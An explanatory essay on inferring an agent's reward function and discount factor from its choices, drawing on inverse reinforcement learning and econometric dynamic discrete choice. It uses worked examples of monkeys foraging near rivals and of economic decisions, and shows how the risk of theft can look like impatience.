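# Inferring reward and discounting from the behaviour of agents acting among rivals

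## The inference problem and the models it uses

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers an agent's reward function from its observed behaviour. The reward function specifies how much the agent values taking each action in each situation. Economists study a very similar problem under the name dynamic discrete choice. Most work in both fields treats how much the agent cares about the future as known and infers only the reward function. Inferring both is harder, especially when the agent competes with rivals for the same food, fish or customers.

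A wild vervet monkey sometimes passes a platform of corn to reach half a banana farther away while a dominant monkey sits close by. *Think Fast!* (2022), a field experiment in Uganda, recorded many such choices, though monkeys foraging alone usually took the shortest route. The monkey may skip the corn because it values the banana enough to justify the detour. It may care little about food that comes later, and so want the best item now. Or it may be patient and only moderately fond of bananas, but expect the other monkey to take whichever food it leaves for later.

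All three explanations fit easily, as an example with made-up numbers shows. The corn is worth 1 and the banana 5, and going to the banana first subtracts 1 for the extra walking. The monkey eats the second item one step after the first, and multiplies that item's value by 0.9 for the delay. When the monkey is alone, it gets 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 by starting with the corn and 5 + 0.9 × 1 − 1 = 4.9 by starting with the banana, so it starts with the corn. Each later row of the table changes one number.

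| Monkey | Banana's value | Weight on next step | Chance of losing the second item | Corn first | Banana first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, alone | 5 | 0.9 | 0 | **5.5** | 4.9 |
| Prizes the banana | 12 | 0.9 | 0 | 11.8 | **11.9** |
| Impatient | 5 | 0.7 | 0 | 4.5 | **4.7** |
| Expects a theft | 5 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 4.6 | **4.72** |

Every change sends the monkey to the banana, so someone who saw only the trial with the competitor present could not tell which row was right. Field evidence does not settle the question in general either. In a different layout, *Challenging the contest vs. scramble dichotomy in social competition* found that vervets started fairly consistently at the richest platform across all trials. This could mean that they valued the banana highly, but that platform was also closer to a second banana.

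### One agent: the Markov decision process

The standard model for choices like these is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states s, a set of actions a, transition probabilities P(s′|s,a) for the next state given the current state and action, a reward function r(s,a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. (Economics papers usually write β for γ.) "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state has to include everything that affects what comes next. Here, the state must record both the monkey's position and which platforms still have food on them.

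An agent with discount factor γ values a reward t steps away at γ^t times the value of the same reward now. If γ = 0.9, food ten steps away is worth about 35 per cent as much as food now, and if γ = 0, any later food is worth nothing. The reward function is often a weighted sum of features, such as the kind of food and the distance to it, in which case inferring the reward means inferring the weights w.

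A policy π(a|s) gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. The value function V(s) is the discounted reward the agent can expect from state s onwards, and for an agent that always chooses best it satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) ]

This equation makes today's decision a matter of one reward plus the discounted value of wherever the action leads. It also makes trouble for anyone with data. Barring ties, the best policy picks a single action in each state with certainty, whereas real animals and people in the same state do different things on different days. One choice that the model rules out is enough to give the whole data set a probability of zero. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of both literatures, describe this as statistical degeneracy, and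 the remedy in both fields is to soften the maximum:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

V(s) = σ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/σ)

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/σ)

The sum in the first line runs over next states, and the sum in the second runs over actions. Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a now and continuing from there. V(s) is a "soft" maximum of the Q values, always a little above the largest when there is more than one option. With σ = 1, for example, a state with two options worth 5 each has a value of about 5.69. The last line is softmax choice, in which better actions are exponentially more likely. As the temperature σ falls towards zero, the three lines reduce to the ordinary Bellman equation and its deterministic choice.

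### Two stories behind one formula

Economists and machine learning researchers reached these equations by different routes, and they disagree about what the randomness is.

In dynamic discrete choice, the agent chooses deterministically, but each action carries a small extra reward, called a preference shock, which the agent sees and the observer does not. For example, the monkey may have a sore foot or a full stomach. The agent adds each action's shock to its Q value and chooses the action with the highest total. If the shocks are drawn independently for each action at every step from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail) with mean zero and scale σ, then the softmax formula gives exactly the probability of each action, and the expected value of the highest total is exactly σ log Σ exp(Q/σ).

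The IRL route replaces the hidden shocks with a bonus added to the reward at each step, equal to σ times the entropy of the policy. Entropy, −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), is zero when the agent is certain to take one action and largest when every action is equally likely. An agent that maximises reward plus this bonus therefore mixes its actions, and the best mixture is again softmax.

Rawat and Rust attribute the agreement between the two to a property of the Gumbel shocks. When the agent takes action a, the shock attached to it averages −σ log π(a|s), because an agent takes a rarely chosen action only when its shock is unusually large. With σ = 1, the average shock is about 3 for an action chosen 5 per cent of the time and about 0.05 for one chosen 95 per cent of the time. The average over all actions, weighted by how often each is chosen, is σ times the entropy. Economists interpret this quantity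 as unobserved reward, while IRL researchers interpret it as a taste for variety.

Data on choices cannot separate the two accounts, because they predict the same choice probabilities. Rawat and Rust doubt the entropy account as psychology, since it is not clear why anyone should care about the entropy of their own policy, as opposed to what the policy gets them. Their objection seems right for a foraging animal, and hidden shocks are more plausible there. One defence treats entropy as the cost of gathering information about the options, but Rawat and Rust point out that this covers a one-off choice and would need extending to sequences.

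Another version treats unexpected choices as mistakes. Early Bayesian work on IRL applied the softmax formula to Q values from the ordinary Bellman equation, so the agent makes mistakes in the current period but plans as if it will choose perfectly from the next period on. The fitted rewards can differ from those of the soft equations. The interpretation can differ too, because a surprising choice here makes the agent worse off, whereas under the shock account it was the agent's best choice at the time.

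### Discounting is not randomness, and not quite horizon

A low γ and a high σ can both make an agent look careless about the future, but they affect its choices differently. For the baseline monkey in the table, starting with the corn is better by 0.6. It starts with the banana about once in 400 trials when σ = 0.1, in 35 per cent of trials when σ = 1, and in just over 48 per cent when σ = 10. More noise moves this share towards 50 per cent but never above it. If γ is lowered to 0.7, the banana becomes the better option, and less noise then makes the "impatient" choice more common, raising its share from 55 per cent at σ = 1 to 88 per cent at σ = 0.1.

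Doubling every reward and the temperature σ leaves every choice probability unchanged. Behaviour therefore determines the weights w only relative to σ, and the observer has to set the scale by convention.

Planning horizon, the number of steps the agent looks ahead, is closer to γ, and many papers conflate them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) describes the horizon as encoded in the discount factor. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu, 2023) treats the two as interchangeable because both determine how much future rewards count. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) treats them as different discount functions. An exponential discounter gives a reward at delay t the weight γ^t, while a bounded planner gives full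 weight to rewards within n steps and none to later ones.

These two models value delayed rewards differently. A bounded planner with n = 5 values a banana equally whether it arrives in one step or in five, and ignores one six steps away, however large it is. An agent with γ = 0.9 values the banana less with every step of delay, but at six steps still counts it at 53 per cent of its full value. Delaying a reward from two steps to four would distinguish them, because only the discounting agent would value it less.

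Xu and colleagues also give a reason to be careful with any fitted γ. They prove a bound on how far a learned policy falls short of the observed expert's. One part of the bound grows with the γ used in learning, because a longer horizon makes more policies available and so gives more ways to overfit a small data set. The other part shrinks as that γ approaches the expert's. With little data, the best imitation can therefore come from a γ below the expert's own. A γ chosen for good imitation is useful for building a robot, but it does not estimate the expert's patience.

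### Adding a rival: the Markov game

A Markov game extends an MDP from one decision maker to several. *Learning the Discount Factor in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng, 2023) sets out the two-player case. Each player i has its own actions, its own reward function r_i(s, a_i, a_j), which may depend on the other player's action, and its own discount factor γ_i. The next state depends on both players' actions. The focal agent is the player whose reward and discounting the observer wants to know, and the rival is the player competing with it.

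The value of an action to the focal agent now depends on the rival's policy. Starting with the corn was worth 5.5 to the monkey alone and 4.6 when a rival likely to steal was nearby, although the monkey's tastes and patience were the same. An observer can include the rival's behaviour in the transition probabilities, which turns the game back into an MDP for the focal agent. Alternatively, the observer can model both as decision makers who respond to each other, which requires an equilibrium concept such as Nash equilibrium.

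Either way, the focal agent acts on the probabilities it believes. The observer usually assumes rational expectations, meaning that the agent's beliefs match the true frequencies, which can be estimated from data. This is a strong assumption about rivals, because it requires the monkey to know how often that particular competitor steals. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis in which researchers inferred beliefs instead of rewards. They could do this because a server's reward, winning the game, is hardly in doubt, and they attributed the servers' suboptimal play to distorted beliefs.

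### The inverse problem and where it came from

Solving an MDP or a game means computing a policy from rewards, discounting and transitions. The inverse problem is to find the r and γ that produced an agent's recorded behaviour, given the states, actions and transition probabilities. Xu and colleagues define a reward function as feasible if there is some γ under which the observed policy is optimal. This condition is weak, since a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal and therefore satisfies it.

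The econometric line of work starts with Rust (1987), *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, which modelled how Harold Zurcher, the superintendent of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, decided when to replace an engine. Rust estimated the model with a "nested fixed point" algorithm, which solves the agent's whole decision problem again for each trial set of parameters. As Ferrall (2021) recounts in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, Rust also compared a monthly discount factor of 0, meaning a manager who ignores the future, with one of 0.9999, and concluded that the data "clearly reject" the former. Ferrall found discrepancies in the processing of the original data, but the p-values were essentially unchanged in the 2023 version of the replication.

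IRL came a decade later. Russell (1998) posed the problem for machine learning in *Learning agents for uncertain environments*, which cites work by Rust and by the economist Thomas Sargent, so the two fields had some contact from the start. Ng and Russell (2000) supplied the first algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, intending them for teaching machines skilled behaviour and for finding out what reward a natural system is optimising. They also identified degeneracy, the large set of rewards that fit the same policy, as the key difficulty. Neither field has given γ much attention. Rawat and Rust observe that economists often treat it as known, and Zheng, surveying IRL in 2023, knew of only one earlier project that tried to recover it together with the reward weights.

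Recovering rewards is harder than copying behaviour, but a copied policy is of little use once conditions change. For example, Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, and the tax has varied so little over the years that economists could not tell from past behaviour alone what a lower tax would do. They instead estimated car buyers' preferences and used them to compute how the market would respond.

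Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have a similar interest, because a machine could learn those goals by watching people. Skalse and Abate argue that a wrong reward function does no harm if the aim is only to imitate and the imitation works, but that the function has to be right if the aim is to learn what someone wants. A machine that acts on the inferred function inherits every error in it. Rawat and Rust give the example of a self-driving car whose reward function is inferred from city driving. If the inference has confused the drivers' preferences with the way city traffic moves, the car may do well in town but fail on country roads.

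Such a machine would make mistakes about the monkeys in the table as soon as the rival left. The monkey that prizes bananas and the impatient one would still go to the banana first, but the one that feared a theft would again start with the corn.

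## What a lone agent's choices reveal about its reward and discounting

A monkey with no rival nearby has no theft to guard against, so if it skips the corn for the banana, the remaining explanations are its tastes and its impatience. Its choices alone do not show how much each contributes. Even an observer who already knows the discount factor γ cannot determine the reward function from those choices, and this section starts with that simpler case.

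### Rewards that are equivalent at a known γ

Suppose an agent can follow a two-step path from a start state through a middle state to an end state. One reward function gives 0 for the first step and 2 for the second, while another gives 9 and then −8. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the path is worth 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 under the first function and 9 − 0.9 × 8 = 1.8 under the second. The agent takes the path equally often under both, whatever its alternatives are.

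An observer can build any number of such pairs by choosing a number Φ(s) for each state and adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. In the example, Φ is 10 at the middle state and 0 elsewhere, so the reward is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 for the first step and 2 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −8 for the second. The addition lowers Q(s,a) by the same amount, Φ(s), for every action open to the agent in state s, so the differences between actions and the softmax probabilities don't change. Rawat and Rust trace this result to a 1999 paper by Ng and colleagues, who called the addition potential-based reward shaping.

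What the observer adds depends on γ, so rewards that are equivalent at one discount factor are not equivalent at another. At γ = 0.5, the path in the example is worth 1 under the original rewards and 5 under the shaped ones. An agent that could have 1.5 at once would usually turn the path down under the original rewards and nearly always take it under the shaped ones.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how far the ambiguity extends for an agent that chooses by softmax. Fix the environment, γ and σ, and pick any function v(s) at all. Exactly one reward function then produces the observed policy and has v as its value function:

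r(s,a) = σ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′)

The agent's behaviour determines the first term but not v. With 10 states and 3 actions, there are 30 rewards to find, but the probabilities in each state must add up to one, so the policy supplies only 20 independent numbers. That is 10 too few, one for each state. Setting v to zero everywhere gives r(s,a) = σ log π(a|s), which means that in each state the agent gets the most reward from the actions it is most likely to take. Rawat and Rust point out that this reward fits any behaviour perfectly.

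Rewards that fit an agent's behaviour perfectly can still predict the wrong choice once the environment changes. Suppose the path now ends at the middle state half the time, with no further reward. Under the original rewards, with γ = 0.9, the path is worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.9, so the agent should prefer an immediate 1.5. An observer who had inferred rewards of 9 and −8 would value the path at 9 − 0.9 × 0.5 × 8 = 5.4 and predict the opposite. The shaped rewards matched the original ones only while each step led to the same state as before.

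A common way to identify the rewards is to assume that one action has a known reward in every state, usually zero. This adds just enough information to determine all the other rewards. If the assumption is wrong, the model still fits the observed choices perfectly, so the error cannot be detected from those choices. The model's predictions for a new environment may then be wrong.

### Learning from a second agent or a second environment

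Observing more varied behaviour is a better remedy, when possible. In the example, the two reward functions lead to the same behaviour in an agent with γ = 0.9 but different behaviour in an agent with γ = 0.5. An observer who watched both agents and knew they shared a reward function could tell which function was right.

Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this for two softmax agents with the same reward and different known discount factors, or for one agent in two environments with different transition probabilities. The formula above gives an expression for the reward from each policy. Setting the two expressions equal gives one linear equation for every state and action, and the only unknowns are the two value functions. With three or more actions, there are more equations than unknowns. If the solutions differ only by the shift in values that comes from adding a constant to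 the reward, the observer recovers the reward up to that constant. No choice could reveal the constant, because an agent that receives an extra 5 at every step, whatever it does, has no reason to act differently.

Even when the equations have a unique solution, they can be of little practical use. In the two-step example, the shaped and original rewards differ in value by 9 − 10γ. For a second agent with γ = 0.5, the difference is 4, which is easy to detect. With γ = 0.89 it is 0.1, and if σ = 1, this changes the agent's chance of choosing the path over the 1.5 from about 57 to 59 per cent. An observer would need thousands of trials to detect this difference.

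Cao and colleagues' condition is hard to check for a particular environment. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) replaced it with an equivalent condition that a computer can test by finding the rank of a matrix. When the two agents share an environment and differ only in γ, whether the reward can be recovered depends on what their actions can influence. It cannot be recovered if the states can be given scores, not all equal, such that in each state every action leads to the same expected score at the next step.

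A monkey may enjoy sunshine, but its choices don't depend on how much, because it cannot change the weather. Rolland and colleagues prove that whenever the state includes a variable like this, which changes regardless of what the agent does, an observer cannot recover the full reward from any number of agents. Often the observer doesn't need the full reward. They can predict where the monkey forages without knowing how much it likes the sun, as long as that doesn't change the value of one route relative to another.

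Rolland and colleagues also show that recovering the reward is easier when it is a weighted sum of a few features, because there are fewer numbers to find. Work on animals usually uses rewards of this form. The risk then lies in the choice of features, since the effect of any preference they leave out has to show up elsewhere in the fitted model.

Observing one agent can sometimes be as informative as observing two, if its task has a known end. The agent gives the future a lot of weight when many steps remain and none on the last step. If its reward function stays the same throughout, the changes in its behaviour supply the extra equations. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which an observer who knows γ and the value of finishing in each state can recover the reward up to a constant. The agent must be able to reach every state, and its possible courses of action must differ enough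 in how long they keep it in each state.

### Choosing between a small reward now and a larger one later

All of these results assume that γ is known. Suppose instead that it is unknown, and that an agent can take a reward of 1 now or wait one step for a reward of R. With σ = 1, the log-odds of waiting (the log of the ratio of the probability of waiting to the probability of taking) equals γR − 1.

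An agent with discount factor γ = 0.9 and larger reward R = 2 has log-odds of waiting of 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8. An agent with γ = 0.6 and R = 3 has the same log-odds, so both wait in 69 per cent of trials. An observer cannot tell from any number of these trials whether an agent is patient and values the larger reward moderately, or is impatient and values it highly.

Testing a second delay distinguishes the two agents. If the larger reward arrives after two steps, the log-odds of waiting becomes γ²R − 1, which is 0.62 for the patient agent and 0.08 for the impatient one, so they wait in 65 and 52 per cent of trials. The observer can also solve for both unknowns. For the patient agent, adding 1 to the log-odds at each delay gives γR = 1.8 and γ²R = 1.62. Dividing the second by the first gives γ = 0.9, and therefore R = 2.

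The calculation worked because the observer knew that the smaller reward was worth 1 and that σ was 1. The last row of this table shows an agent with a different σ.

| γ | R | σ | Log-odds, one step | Log-odds, two steps | Log-odds, three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.458 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.08 | −0.352 |
| 0.8 | 11.25 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.476 |

The noisy agent in the last row values the larger reward more than five times as highly as the agent in the top row and discounts it more steeply, yet the two behave identically at both of the shorter delays. Fixing σ at 1 by convention does not help an observer who does not know the value of the smaller reward, because the noisy agent then has a larger reward of 1.125 and a smaller one of 0.1.

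A third delay would distinguish them in principle, but the difference is small: log-odds of 0.458 and 0.476 mean waiting in 61.3 and 61.7 per cent of trials. Telling the two apart with any confidence would take roughly 50,000 trials at that delay. No field experiment on monkeys comes close to that number, so the question can remain open in practice.

The calculation also relied on exponential discounting, which makes the weight on a two-step delay the square of the weight on a one-step delay. If the two weights could be any numbers, every value of R would fit. The calculation further assumed that a longer wait does nothing except postpone the reward. If waiting is tiring or dangerous, a monkey that rarely waits two steps may be avoiding the wait rather than discounting the food.

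### Why choices alone never determine the discount factor

Economists call a quantity identified if unlimited data of the given kind, together with the stated assumptions, would determine it. Rust (1994) showed that dynamic discrete choice models are generally not identified. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, worked out exactly what the observer has to supply: the discount factor, the distribution of the preference shocks, and the agent's present and future rewards from one reference action. Whatever the observer supplies, exactly one set of rewards for the other actions fits the data, so a different discount factor leads to different rewards that fit equally well.

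One consequence, which Magnac and Thesmar credit to the economist Charles Manski, is that γ = 0 always fits the observed choices. In the waiting example, an agent with γ = 0 that gets an immediate reward of 1.8 for beginning a one-step wait and 1.62 for beginning a two-step wait makes the same choices as the agent with γ = 0.9 and R = 2. Nobody would believe this of a monkey, but only because of what people already know about monkeys and food, which can't be learned from the choices.

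Economists who treat γ as known usually set it to a plausible value such as 0.95. Abbring and Daljord (2018) object in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that this value often has no economic justification, and that estimates of discount factors vary widely between populations and kinds of choice. They looked for assumptions that would let the data determine γ.

### An equation with only the discount factor in it

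They start from an equation that gives the reward of any action in terms of observed behaviour and γ, which takes three steps to derive. Let a₀ be a reference action whose reward is zero in every state, and set σ = 1.

The softmax formula says that log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Applied to the reference action, it gives

V(s) = Q(s,a₀) + m(s), where m(s) = −log π(a₀|s)

The quantity m(s) measures how much the agent gains from having options besides a₀. It is close to zero where the agent nearly always picks a₀ and large where it hardly ever does. The observer can calculate it from the recorded choices.

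Since a₀ pays nothing now, Q(s,a₀) is just the discounted value of the next state. Substituting this gives

V(s) = m(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a₀) V(s′)

For any given γ, this is a set of linear equations, one per state, with a single solution. The observer can therefore calculate every state's value without knowing any other reward.

The last step is to compare action a with the reference action. The log-odds of choosing a over a₀ equals Q(s,a) − Q(s,a₀), and rearranging gives the payoff equation:

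r(s,a) = log[π(a|s)/π(a₀|s)] − γD(s,a)

D(s,a) = Σ [P(s′|s,a) − P(s′|s,a₀)] V(s′)

D(s,a) is the difference that choosing a makes to the agent's future. Everything on the right-hand side comes from the data except γ, which also enters through V. Any γ between 0 and 1 gives a reward function, which is again Magnac and Thesmar's result.

To get further, the observer needs an exclusion restriction, an assumption that some variable changes the agent's future prospects but not its current reward. Suppose action a pays the same in states s₁ and s₂. Subtracting one payoff equation from the other makes the reward cancel:

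(log-odds of a in s₁) − (log-odds of a in s₂) = γ[D(s₁,a) − D(s₂,a)]

The left-hand side is an observed difference in behaviour between the two states, and on the right γ is the only unknown.

Abbring and Daljord illustrate this with a simplified model of women deciding whether to work. A woman is a novice, a learner or a seasoned worker. Working gives novices and learners a reward of −0.5 and seasoned workers a reward of 0.5. A novice or learner who works moves up a level with probability 0.75, and a learner or seasoned worker who stays at home drops a level with probability 0.5. Someone who ignored the future would work equally often as a novice and as a learner. In the model, learners work 56 per cent of the time and novices 44 per cent, because learners are one step from the better reward and have experience to lose. The difference in log-odds is 0.49, and only a discount factor of γ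 = 0.8 produces it.

The same example shows how an error in γ causes an error in the inferred reward. At γ = 0.5 the equation accounts for a difference of only about 0.2. An economist who fixed γ at 0.5 and did not assume equal rewards would attribute the remaining 0.3 to learners enjoying their work more than novices do.

Several studies of real behaviour use this reasoning. Finkelstein and colleagues (2015) studied Americans whose insurance plan charged them 25 per cent of the cost of their drugs until the year's total reached $2,510, and the full cost from there up to $5,726. A patient who looks ahead begins to cut back while approaching the threshold, whereas one who ignores the future buys less only after crossing it. The exclusion restriction is that a given prescription is worth as much to a patient who has spent $2,400 as to one who has spent $1,500, which is open to doubt because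 people who have spent more are likely to be sicker. Rossi (2018) found that drivers in a petrol station's loyalty scheme filled up more often as they got closer to a reward. Competitors can also provide exclusion restrictions when their presence changes what an agent can expect later without changing what it gets now.

### When the equation has more than one solution

Abbring and Daljord show that a valid exclusion restriction often leaves several candidates for the discount factor γ, although economists had generally assumed that it leaves only one. The observed difference in log-odds equals γ times D, the difference in the agent's future prospects between the two states, and D itself depends on γ. In one of their numerical examples, the difference in log-odds is 0.04, and both γ = 0.34 and γ = 0.95 solve the equation. At 0.34 the agent cares little about the future but D is about 0.12,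 whereas at 0.95 it cares a great deal but D is only about 0.042, because the distant consequences largely cancel the near ones.

Magnac and Thesmar had proposed an exclusion restriction that does give a single value of γ. It applies to what they call the current value of an action a, which is the difference in value between two plans. In the first, the agent takes a now and a reference action next. In the second, it takes the reference action both times. Both plans then continue with the best available actions. The restriction is that this difference is the same in two states, which gives an equation linear in γ. For the data in the last example, the solution is γ = 0.31.

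The assumption is hard to justify because a current value already includes part of the agent's future, so a variable that changes future prospects will usually change the current value as well. Economists have nonetheless cited the result in support of the simpler restriction on rewards. Abbring and Daljord give the example of Bayer and colleagues (2016), who studied where people choose to live and argued that a neighbourhood's past amenities help to predict its future ones without affecting how pleasant it is today. That is a sensible restriction on rewards, but it narrows γ to a set of candidates and does not guarantee a single value.

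The equation has a single solution for γ if the reference action erases the effect of everything before it. V then drops out, except for the part that the observer can measure directly, and the equation becomes linear in γ. Replacing a bus engine is an example, since the new engine starts at zero miles whatever the old one had done. The exclusion restriction would then be that running a bus costs the same at two different mileages, which Abbring and Daljord themselves call questionable. If the reference action takes several steps to erase the past, there can be as many solutions as steps.

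A task with a known final period can also help. There are no future rewards to consider on the last step, so the log-odds give the reward directly, and on the step before it γ is the only unknown. This works only if the action gives the same reward on both steps. Magnac and Thesmar showed that a final date alone does not help.

γ also has to matter to the decision. Abbring and Daljord consider a firm that decides each year whether to serve a market. If it can enter and leave at no cost, it does best by looking only at this year's profit, and a patient firm and an impatient one behave identically. A monkey whose choice of platform has no effect on what it can eat later would be equally uninformative.

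An observer with two exclusion restrictions gets two equations, and the true discount factor γ must solve both. In one example, the solutions are 0.17 and 0.90 for one equation and 0.07 and 0.90 for the other, so γ must be 0.90. Sampling error can make the wrong solutions match more closely than the right ones. When Abbring and Daljord added it to the same example, the solutions became 0.16 and 0.91 for one equation and 0.25 and 0.68 for the other, so the two low values were closest even though the true γ was 0.90. They recommend reporting every value that the data do not reject, which here means 0.10 to 0.28 and 0.79 to 0.91. A single estimate with a standard error would leave out one of these ranges.

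Exclusion restrictions also make the model testable, because without one the observer can always find a reward function that fits the behaviour. If no γ between 0 and 1 solves the equation that a restriction gives, at least one assumption is wrong. The test can miss errors, though, because the equation may have a solution even when the restriction is false, and the observer would then unknowingly accept a wrong γ.

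Komarova, Sanches and colleagues (2018) showed that γ can be identified without an exclusion restriction by assuming a particular mathematical form for the reward. Such results also depend on knowing the distribution of the preference shocks. Abbring and Daljord cite work by Norets and Tang in which γ can be narrowed only to a set of values, not a single one, once the shocks may depart from the assumed distribution. If almost nothing is assumed about the distribution, every γ from 0 to 1 fits the observed choices.

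### Several agents with one reward and unknown patience

Cao and colleagues needed two agents with known discount factors. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao and colleagues studied the case where several agents share a reward function and the observer knows none of their discount factors. Their example is an intensive care unit where all the doctors want patients to recover, but some take them off ventilators sooner because they give more weight to immediate progress.

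Yao and colleagues show that two of the most widely used IRL methods fail when extended to search over the discount factors as well as the reward.

Linear programming IRL, which goes back to Ng and Russell, looks for a reward that makes each observed action better than the next best one by as wide a margin as possible, with a penalty on large rewards. When the search includes the discount factors, it sometimes assigns the same γ to agents who behave differently. Agents with the same reward and the same γ face the same problem, so their different policies would have to be equally good everywhere, and the model no longer explains why they differ. A corrected version first finds the states where one agent's action can be strictly better than the alternatives, then maximizes the smallest margin in those states.

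Maximum causal entropy IRL finds the most random policy that collects the same discounted total of each feature as the observed agent. When γ is known and the reward is a weighted sum of features, this is equivalent to choosing the reward under which the observed behaviour is most likely, which is easier to compute. When the discount factors are unknown, the two problems are no longer equivalent, and the most likely reward may fail to reproduce the agents' policies. Part of the reason is that the likelihood in this method discounts later choices by γ. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so a lower γ can raise this likelihood just by giving less weight to most of the data. An ordinary likelihood avoids this problem because it counts every choice equally.

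For both methods, Yao and colleagues split the search into two steps. The inner step finds the best reward for a given set of discount factors. The outer step chooses which set to try next using Bayesian optimisation, a search technique suited to problems where each trial takes a lot of computation. On the simplest test problem, this took at most 100 trials, whereas checking every combination of three discount factors in steps of 0.01 would take about a million.

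It can be proved that if the assumed discount factors are wrong, either no reward function reproduces all the policies, or exactly one does, up to a constant, and it need not be the true one. An observer who finds no solution knows that something is wrong, but one who finds a perfect fit may accept a false reward without noticing.

How often this happens depends on the number of agents. The experiments used three small artificial problems, such as choosing between a small reward nearby and a large one far away. With three agents, a search over discount factors in steps of 0.01 found a reward that reproduced all the policies only at the true discount factors. With two agents, in the one problem with a reported result, every pair of discount factors tried had a reward that fitted perfectly. About 40 per cent of those rewards did badly when used to plan in new tasks.

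The paper's evidence is weaker than Rawat and Rust suggest when they cite it as showing that agents with different horizons identify both the reward and the discount factors. The result for three agents comes from a numerical search on three small problems, using the agents' exact policies with no sampling error, and the paper leaves the general conditions for future work. On the simplest problem, the linear programming method put the three agents in the right order of patience but did not recover their true discount factors, which it estimated at roughly 0, 0.35 and 1. The learned rewards still mostly carried over well to new tasks, except for those that the entropy method produced on that same problem.

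These inferences depend on the agents sharing a reward function, which is more plausible for doctors in one hospital than for monkeys that differ in age, rank and hunger. Suppose two monkeys both have γ = 0.9, but the larger reward is worth 2 to the first and 1.5 to the second. With a one-step delay, their log-odds of waiting are 0.8 and 0.35. An observer who assumes that the reward is worth 2 to both will conclude that the second monkey has γ = 0.675 and is less patient, when in fact it values the food less. A two-step delay would reveal the error, because a monkey with γ = 0.675 would wait in 48 per cent of trials, whereas the second monkey would wait in 55 per cent.

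## How the threat from a rival resembles impatience

A monkey can also look less patient than it is because it expects a theft. Take the monkey with γ = 0.9 that chooses between a reward of 1 now and a reward of R = 2 later, and put a rival near the larger reward. At each step of the wait, the rival takes that reward with probability h. The reward survives t steps with probability (1−h)^t, and the monkey discounts it by γ^t, so at the start of the wait it is worth

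γ^t (1−h)^t R = (γ(1−h))^t R

With h = 1/3, γ(1−h) is 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6. The monkey behaves exactly like one that has γ = 0.6 and no rival, so an observer who leaves the rival out of the model will infer 0.6. This is the effective discount factor, the value inferred from behaviour when the model omits the risk of losing a resource.

### Why more delays do not help

Testing a second delay separated patience from the value of the larger reward for a lone agent, but it does not separate patience from the fear of theft. The table gives the share of trials in which each monkey waits, with σ = 1.

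| Monkey | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9, alone | 69% | 65% | 61% |
| γ = 0.9, rival with h = 1/3 | 55% | 43% | 36% |
| γ = 0.6, alone | 55% | 43% | 36% |

An observer who uses the first two delays to solve for γ and R, as with a lone agent, gets γ = 0.6 and R = 2 for the monkey with the rival. The estimate of R is correct, but the estimate of γ is wrong. Longer delays fit the same wrong estimate, because each extra step multiplies the value by γ(1−h) again, so the observer can't separate γ from 1−h.

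Any pair for which γ(1 − h) = 0.6 fits equally well, such as γ = 0.75 with h = 0.2. Since h cannot be negative and γ cannot exceed 1, the data limit γ to between 0.6 and 1, and h to between 0 and 0.4. That is still a very wide range. The monkey could value food ten steps away at anything from 0.6 per cent of its full value (if γ = 0.6) to all of it (if γ = 1).

One solution is to estimate h from how often the rival takes the food, then divide the effective discount factor, 0.6, by 1−h to get γ. A precise estimate requires many observations. If the rival takes the food in 10 steps out of 30, a 95 per cent confidence interval for h runs from about 0.19 to 0.51. Even if the observer knows the effective discount factor exactly, γ could then be anything from 0.74 to 1. If the rival takes the food in 100 steps out of 300, the range narrows to between 0.84 and 0.98.

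The other solution is to compare the monkey's choices with and without the rival. Trials without the rival give γ = 0.9 and trials with it give 0.6, so 1−h = 0.6/0.9 = 2/3. This recovers the h that the monkey acts on, even if the monkey misjudges the risk. However, it assumes that the rival changes only the risk of theft. If the monkey also dislikes sitting near a dominant animal, the observer will mistake some of that dislike for fear of theft.

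### When the risk varies or the agent misjudges it

The simple product applies only if h is the same at every step, the agent knows h, and the agent's actions don't change it.

Suppose first that the rival makes only one attempt, just as the monkey reaches for the larger reward, and succeeds a third of the time. The weights on delays of one, two and three steps are now 0.6, 0.54 and 0.486. Each extra step reduces the weight by only 10 per cent, so an observer who compares the delays will judge the monkey's patience correctly (γ = 0.9) but underestimate how much it values the larger reward (1.33 instead of 2).

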